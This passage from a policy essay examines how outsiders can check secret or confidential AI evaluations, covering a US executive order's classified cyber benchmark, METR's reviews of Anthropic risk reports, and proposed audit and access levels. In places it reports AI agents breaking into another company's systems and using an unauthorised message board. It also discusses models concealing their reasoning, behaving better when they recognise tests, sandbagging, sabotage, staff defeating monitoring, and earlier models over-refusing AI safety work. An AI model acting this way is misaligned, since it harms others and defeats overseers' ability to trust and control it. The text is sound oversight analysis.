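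The board's last listed assignment concerned AI. Officials asked a working group to recommend ways to reduce the risks from computer models and data that could help someone design a dangerous germ. Among other things, the group was to explore how to evaluate whether AI models can and will assist with particular dual-use tasks in biology. It was to advise on methods rather than audit secret results. NIH's page lists no report from the group, and none of the posts it lists for the five remaining members suggests experience of testing AI models.

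## The US government's classified testing of AI models

Other parts of the government were already testing AI models while the biosecurity board's working group was considering how to evaluate them. Some of the tests were classified, and since June 2026 a presidential order has made a secret benchmark the centre of the government's effort. The order does not require anyone outside the government to check the results.

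### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit of the Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release. The department renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and a year later Congress had still not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

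The unit published some of its results, including joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. In one test, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models tested. The exercises were public, so another laboratory could try them on the released model. In September 2025 CAISI also published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

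In November 2024 the institute set up a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and health departments. The group was meant to pool their expertise and develop new tests. The government announced the group's members and purpose but seems never to have published its results.

The most secret tests concerned nuclear weapons. In 2024 NNSA, which runs the warhead programme, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a Top Secret environment to find out whether they would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic itself could not examine the tests in detail. The company explained in its 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4 that NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance with it, to protect nuclear secrets.

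In August 2025 Anthropic did publish one number from this work. It reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests for a classifier, built with NNSA's help, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. This figure does not measure how much Claude could help someone design a bomb, which is the question NNSA was best placed to answer.

### What the order requires

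President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that Trump had called off a signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

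Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the code-breaking agency NSA and the government's civilian cyber security agency, CISA, lead this work. They must consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department through its standards agency, NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

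The director of NSA makes the final determination after consulting White House and defence officials. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because "such a determination" could mean only the choice of threshold. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists interprets it to mean that the director both sets the threshold and decides whether each model has crossed it.

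The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners, which the government helps to choose, receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this limited release, although many news reports have said they come before the model's launch.

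The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISI's earlier joint tests had covered both biology and hacking. The order also leaves open what should happen if the agencies find a covered model dangerous. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could show the results to outside scientists but are not required to.

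Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The clause applies only to Section 3, so officials can still use powers they have under other laws.

According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), the Commerce Department directed Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited an undisclosed security concern, which they later described as a narrow way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Participation in the framework is legally voluntary, but a company deciding whether to cooperate knows that the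 same government can interrupt its business at a few hours' notice.

### A framework the companies had read

The 60-day deadline for the framework was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished on time. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits.

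Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on the day of the announcement. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Most of their nine questions concerned the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so and a company's right to respond. In the fourth, they asked whether "independent, third-party experts" could take part in the benchmarking, in what capacity and under what law. Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers on 6 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

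Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to obtain it. In September the government released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus received a copy and found nearly everything of substance blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could report little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. Protect Democracy continued its lawsuit. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions about it, including which models it covers.

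The government does not have to publish the results of its reviews, and neither it nor the companies have to say which developers took part. The public knows about one case because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered in September that the company had submitted its Astra model. He called the process "productive", CBS News reported. Outsiders cannot tell from his account whether Astra crossed the threshold or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

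The order describes the benchmark, but not the framework, as classified. Keeping the framework secret therefore looks like a separate decision, and the reasons for it are harder to guess because three of the companies the framework applies to have already commented on a draft. Those companies may not have seen the benchmark, but they have had a chance to influence the rules for testing their products, while independent scientists have not been able to read those rules.

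### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI might have offset some of this secrecy by continuing to publish its own assessments. By August, Congress was asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The news agency did not report who made the decision or why. OpenAI had called for more money and support for CAISI, whose budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

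The unit also had trouble keeping a leader. Officials fired one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute then became acting director. In the autumn the administration renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preferred term for AI.

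In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the unit six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises the report. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

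Some observers thought the change could bring the unit more influence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The former officials did not claim that anyone had altered a result, but the arrangement makes alterations harder to detect because CAISI no longer publishes results that outsiders could compare with official statements. It also connects the testers to the officials who use their work. The order requires the NSA director to consult Kratsios and Cairncross when deciding what counts as a covered model.

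### What needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep part of the benchmark secret. A test of advanced hacking may use unpatched software flaws or methods that NSA uses against foreign computers. Publishing those tasks could help attackers directly and, as with biology questions, let later models learn the answers. Companies also have reason to demand confidentiality, because they are lending the government valuable unreleased products.

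De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but argues that the government can publish its rules while keeping its methods secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length or computer performance at which the controls applied, and kept its assessment methods classified. A company could tell whether the rules covered its product without learning how officials would attack it. De Mooy proposes similar public criteria, based on computing power or capabilities, for deciding which AI models undergo classified tests.

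The comparison with encryption is useful but imperfect. Anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but a model's hacking score depends partly on how testers draw out its abilities. A published threshold would mean little unless the government also described those methods, and a company might hold back a model's performance to stay just below the threshold. The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure, but a model trained with less of it can still be good at hacking.

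Those difficulties do not apply to the framework's procedures. The government could publish the legal basis for a review, the deadlines, the names of participating companies and the process for contesting a decision without revealing any test questions. It could also announce after each review whether the model was covered. A foreign government might learn from this that NSA considers the model good at hacking, but very little about how to reproduce that ability.

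Secrecy about procedures also causes problems. The senators warned that customers and allies might turn to Chinese models if they could not predict when officials would restrict an American one. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies in conflict with the administration. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, argued that secrecy encourages corruption and lets avoidable mistakes persist.

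The risk of mistakes matters most for a scientific review because the tests are difficult. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result of a task, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious error and still reach the right result, and testers will miss the error unless they read the whole record of its actions. The same is true of hacking tests, so an auditor who received only NSA's scores could not do the job properly.

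### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposed an outside check in October 2026. The plan, by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, would have the Defense Department appoint some federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities or non-profit companies run these centres under long-term government contracts. Liu's candidates are MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

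The centres would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies that decide. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the federal scheme in which outside assessors examine a cloud service before the government authorises its use. Cleared officials would still make the final decisions. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who receive models early.

An assessor might find a fault that the score alone would not reveal. Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and a threshold of 25, and a model solves 21, so NSA leaves it off the covered list. An assessor reads the records of the 29 failures and finds that in seven of them the model's connection to the target computer broke down. The assessor repairs the connection and repeats those seven tasks, and the model solves five. Its score rises to 26, so it is now covered.

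The research centres already employ technical staff, operate secure facilities and hold contracts with the Defense Department, so using them would avoid much of the delay in clearing a new panel. The centres could also run many tests themselves, unlike most of the panels that reviewed warheads or SKIPJACK. Liu concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and money but considers both manageable.

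Liu also argues that the centres would have no stake in the outcome, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They are therefore independent of the companies, but the government funds them, and the agency whose judgement they would check, NSA, is part of the Defense Department. NSA also sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. Liu presents the centres' existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. Those relationships help with access to secrets, but a centre that depends on an agency for its next contract may hesitate to say that the agency's benchmark is badly designed.

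The plan would work best against technical errors, such as the broken connection in the example, which an assessor can report without embarrassing anyone much. It would work less well against a threshold that officials had set to suit a policy. A university scientist with no defence contracts might challenge such a threshold more freely, so the government could add a few such scientists to the research centre's team.

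### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the main differences between the bill and the order.

| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
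|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Risks | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| When | Before release to trusted partners | Before first release, and again after substantial modification |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| Material | Access to the model | The model, with information on training, safety tests and release plans |
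| Effect on release | None specified | Developers generally have to carry out NSA's recommendations first |

The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. If the government failed to finish a review in time, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline.

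A mistaken assessment under the order can give a false sense of security or lead a company to hand over a model unnecessarily. A mistake under the bill could block a product or force a company to change it, which would strengthen the case for having someone outside NSA examine the evidence.

At an event in Washington on 17 November, Gottheimer argued that private testers could help developers assess their models but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is largely right at present, because a contract with a company does not give a private tester access to NSA's methods, and few private organisations could assemble a team of hackers as expert as NSA's.

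But the government decides who receives a clearance, so outsiders' lack of clearances is partly a result of policy. Officials cleared academics to examine warheads and the secret SKIPJACK cipher when they wanted an outside opinion. Gottheimer was also answering a claim that outsiders could replace NSA. Checking a sample of the agency's results would require far fewer people than running every test, and the five SKIPJACK reviewers did a limited check in a few weeks of part-time work. His argument supports keeping NSA in charge of testing, but it does not rule out outside audits of the agency.

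The House sent the bill to its commerce and intelligence committees. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which may improve the sponsors' prospects (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, and Trump has opposed stricter regulation.

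A rival proposal would strengthen CAISSI instead. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give the unit a firm legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget. De Mooy notes that the draft would also require independent audits, that some states have passed laws on such audits, and that companies have begun hiring their own reviewers.

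### The president's science council

The administration has commissioned one report from people outside the government. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting, the task force decided to ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. The report is to cover cybersecurity, biological safety, control over AI models and accountability.

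The council exists to advise the president on strengthening American leadership in science and technology, according to the White House's page *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). It can have up to 24 members. The Russian outlet The Insider listed the first 13 ordinary members in *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ, среди них Цукерберг, Брин и Хуанг* ("Trump has appointed his AI advisers, among them Zuckerberg, Brin and Huang"). Most were technology executives or investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, whose companies develop advanced models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips those models run on. The physicist John Martinis was the only one the outlet introduced as a scientist.

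Such members know the industry well and could write a useful survey of its risks. But several have large fortunes that depend on how the government treats AI companies. A panel reviewing the government's tests would need more people who have spent their careers testing software, studying dangerous germs or defending computer networks.

The council is also close to the officials responsible for testing. Kratsios, one of its two chairmen, helps manage CAISSI and advise on which models the order covers. The other chairman is the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Hindustan Times reported in *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* that Sacks is also an outside participant in the task force that commissioned the report. The report's sponsor and authors therefore overlap, which was not true of JASON or the National Academies committees.

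A general report on risk is different from an audit, and the council could complete its assignment without learning what score Astra received or how NSA obtained it. No public account of the assignment includes a promise that members will have access to the classified benchmark or to companies' unpublished results. Even members with clearances would have to show a need to know.

The timetable is also unclear. The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027 if the period began when Trump named Clayton. The administration can extend the task force's work and has not announced a separate date for the council. The council had not published a report on AI risks by early December 2026. It may still recommend an independent review of the classified tests, but it is not conducting one with its current members and assignment.

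## Outside reviewers of evaluations that AI companies withhold

AI companies have shown some of their unpublished evidence to outside reviewers, whereas nobody outside the US government is known to have reviewed its classified tests. The companies' reviewers don't need security clearances, because the material is confidential rather than classified, but they need the company's permission. The company usually sets terms for what they may see and publish.

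### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The early reports concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as planting a hidden flaw in computer code. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

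Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests. The public version left out details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and conducts internal research. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were accurate, whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions justified, much as George Pake had vouched for the deletions from the beam weapons study.

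METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. If training rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to leave out its real reasons. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

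This is good evidence that an outsider's questions can correct a company's mistake. But METR had less success checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than an earlier model.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. There were five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding,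 but that some information from one of them could have been released with little downside.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It disagreed about the evidence in two major ways. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios, and METR suspected that the model could recognise them and behave better than usual. METR also thought Anthropic had done too little to establish the upper limit of what the model could do by itself.

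Private correspondence sometimes changed METR's view in ways that readers of the public report could not have predicted. Anthropic disclosed that an experiment testing whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious task had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

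### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's main evidence about the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities was a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three people first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

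METR examined the survey more closely in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI might take over scientific research and speed up harmful discoveries. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance under 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 per cent. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, which might have encouraged reassuring answers.

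Anthropic's private account of the follow-up also showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the claim about all 16 was inaccurate. METR found no sign of strong pressure on the others, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. METR judged the risk to be very low partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer of an unreleased model would not have evidence from public use.

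These reviews also leave a large gap on weapons. METR reviewed neither of the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 report. By 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications had reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next report, from August. Those sections covered misbehaviour by the model and automated research.

### Who controls publication

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could check each review for confidential information. Anthropic could also veto publication of the two reviews of early 2026, but it did not. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, and Anthropic requested no redactions in May. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

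METR could say publicly that it was reviewing both reports, so people would have noticed if a review had not been published, though they would not have known what it contained. All the reviews described here agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so there is no public example of how the company treats a review that disagrees.

Anthropic also revised its reports in response to METR's drafts, and METR then dropped the objections that no longer applied. METR published two versions of its May review, one based on the report it had received and one that allowed for expected corrections. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both versions helps outsiders see what the review changed, whereas readers of the bioterrorism study had to piece together the committee's earlier wording from the department's rebuttal.

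METR gave the four companies in its pilot more freedom. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Participants could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR told readers about such changes only when it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

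### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

The three reviewers had six days in total (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board during the incident, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. Three people could not have examined all of that activity closely in six days, so the reviewers had to be selective.

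Greenblatt reports that OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, but the web version of the full report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers have to rely on that statement because they have no complete account of what OpenAI removed.

### Britain's state evaluator

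The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests on unreleased models, whereas METR's reviewers mostly judged Anthropic's arguments. No British law requires companies to give the institute their models, so its access depends on agreements with them and varies from one test to another.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The institute has had better access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of the software that blocks dangerous conversations, along with details of the software's design and known weaknesses. Testers can use this information to target the weakest points instead of guessing where they are.

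The institute publishes some results for named models, as it did in its joint reports with its American counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but withholds hazardous details and much of its test material. Other findings reach the public through the companies, which decide how much of the institute's evidence to quote. For example, Anthropic mentioned in its report on Opus 4.6 that the institute had found earlier models especially prone to refusing work on AI safety research.

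The institute has also helped try out a possible way to test a model when a government may not want to show a company its questions and the company may not want to hand over its model. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer chip, can run the questions on the model without revealing either to the other side. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic have tested such a system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

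### The European scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act created a panel of technical experts chosen by the European Commission rather than by the companies or their auditors. Members must be independent of AI providers, publish declarations of interests, keep what they learn confidential and take no instructions from anyone. The Commission's 2025 rules for the panel allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

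The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which must include reasons. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for being treated as a systemic risk. The alert does not stop a release, but the Commission may respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model or requiring the company to reduce the risk.

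Panel members who need unpublished information must justify the request to the Commission, which may then demand it from the company. They have no right to enter a company and read its files. The Commission can also appoint members to evaluate a model through its ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including access to its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

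The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 but could not enforce these rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. No qualified alert seems to have become public. The Act does not require the panel to publish its alerts, so the lack of public alerts is weak evidence that the panel has not raised any concerns.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader who hears that independent experts reviewed a model cannot tell whether the experts spent a week with a chatbot or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

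| Level | Duration | What auditors would see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, full safety documents and staff from several departments | Problems in systems they did not sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
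| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites inspected at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, which would help catch a company that had reported only its favourable results. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 is meant to detect determined cheating and could support a treaty between governments. Auditors at that level might need security clearances to see national security information.

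The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor's correct conclusion about the thing examined doesn't hold for the company as a whole. An audit may find that a public chatbot is well protected, even though staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. The company may also loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company and findings to expire when the facts behind them change.

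In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the proposal. This interest does not make the levels wrong, but companies and governments should have their own say on the price and the standard.

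### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues address the narrower question of what an outside tester needs in order to measure a dangerous capability. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and the time available, then combine the three into access levels. These are unrelated to the assurance levels, despite the similar names.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time |
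|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": testers question several versions, including some without safeguards, and read the chain of thought | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how its safeguards work, and the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": testers can also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its words | The above, with detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
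| AL3 | "White-box": testers can also view and change the model's internal states | The above, with full test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access can help testers detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of answering a dangerous question when given a particular short instruction. A black-box tester who asks 100 times with that instruction has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the answer, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. A grey-box tester can give the model the instruction and calculate the answer's probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. This works only if the tester knows what answer to look for, so it does not replace ordinary questioning.

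Further training can reveal abilities that a model's safeguards normally hide. White-box access could help show whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which an outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a model that its developer keeps private, so most of the evidence for its value comes from models anyone can download.

Access, information and time are not simply interchangeable. A tester with a complete list of training data may still miss a hidden trigger that would show up in the model's internal states, and a tester with full access needs time to use it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

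Companies have reason to hesitate over deeper access, which could expose trade secrets or ways around their safeguards. Hackers also target reviewers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and recording what the testers open. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already practical with precautions like these.

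### Where the reviews fall

METR's reviews for Anthropic belong mostly at AAL-1. METR saw some of the documents an AAL-2 auditor would expect, including unredacted risk reports, but it did not repeat Anthropic's own tests, and it interviewed only one employee for the 2025 review. The reviews are harder to place on the access scale because METR was judging an argument. Some of the information it received was good, including internal reviews and sample data, but it did not receive special access to the model for these reviews. The March review took three weeks, and the 2025 review took about ten.

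The UK institute also works at roughly AAL-1 when it tests a model before release. Its knowledge of safeguards has sometimes reached AL2, but its time with Sonnet 4.5 fell short of even AL1. The investigation at OpenAI does not fit either scale well, because it examined something agents had already done. Six days would be short for any of the levels, although Brundage and colleagues want auditors to respond quickly to serious incidents.

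METR has examined particular systems in more depth. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses both times. Attacking a system gives a reviewer evidence that does not depend on the company's description of it. But neither exercise covered a whole company, which AAL-2 would begin to do.

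The European panel could in principle get a high level of access, because the Commission can compel a company to open its model. No evaluation by the panel's members is known, so it is unclear what access they would get in practice.

### Promises, an accord and audit laws

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator who is present throughout development can see a problem before the company has written its report, and can notice when the company's practice differs from its policy. But embedded evaluators may become friendly with the people they watch, and either company could later change its promise.

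Later that month President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that called for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An external audit could mean anything from checking that a company follows its own procedures to repeating the company's most dangerous tests.

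Some states, including California and Illinois, have passed laws on outside audits or assessments. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how far those assessors were involved with each new model. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it had used none. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, though it has an interest in the terms on which auditors would examine it.

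### Choosing, limiting and dismissing a reviewer

The main objection is that a company can arrange a favourable review without lying. Suppose it asks three auditors to test whether its model can help make a toxin. Two insist on testing a version without safeguards, and the third accepts the ordinary product. If the company hires the third, the model will probably refuse most of the questions, and the auditor will honestly report finding little danger.

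Brundage and colleagues propose making this harder through accredited auditors, standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. These rules limit the company's choice, but the company still picks its auditor from a list. The European panel goes further because the Commission appoints its members and companies have no say.

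A company can also limit what a reviewer examines. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. METR takes a milder approach by naming the sections it did not review, so readers of its May review can at least see that the review offers no assurance about weapons.

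Outside reviewers are harder to protect from dismissal while outside review remains voluntary. The British institute keeps its staff and budget even if a company dislikes its findings, but it may lose access to that company's next model.

METR's record suggests that a reviewer can depend on a company's goodwill and still criticise the company sharply. METR told readers that Anthropic's central survey was weak evidence, and Anthropic let METR publish that criticism. A harder test would come if a reviewer concluded, days before an expensive launch, that the model was too dangerous to release. Under the terms of METR's early 2026 reviews, Anthropic could have kept that conclusion from the public.

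## What the cases imply for a panel on restricted AI evaluations

The first table compares how seven of the historical panels worked, and the second compares how their verdicts fared on the three tests of standing.

| Panel | Who chose the members | What they saw | Own tests | What the public received | Who could delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela flash, 1980 | The president's science adviser | Satellite readings and briefings, but not the Navy's full report | No | A lightly redacted report | The White House |
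| Beam weapons, 1987 | The American Physical Society | Secret research, with help from laboratories and contractors | Calculations only | Nearly the whole report | The SDI office and other agencies, which took seven months |
| SKIPJACK, 1993 | NIST, for the government | The whole cipher, with briefings on NSA's attacks | Yes, mostly statistical | An interim report and appendix | The government, though no delay is known |
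| Nuclear testing, 1995 | JASON, whose chairman added four weapons specialists | Design and test records | No | A four-page summary | The Energy Department |
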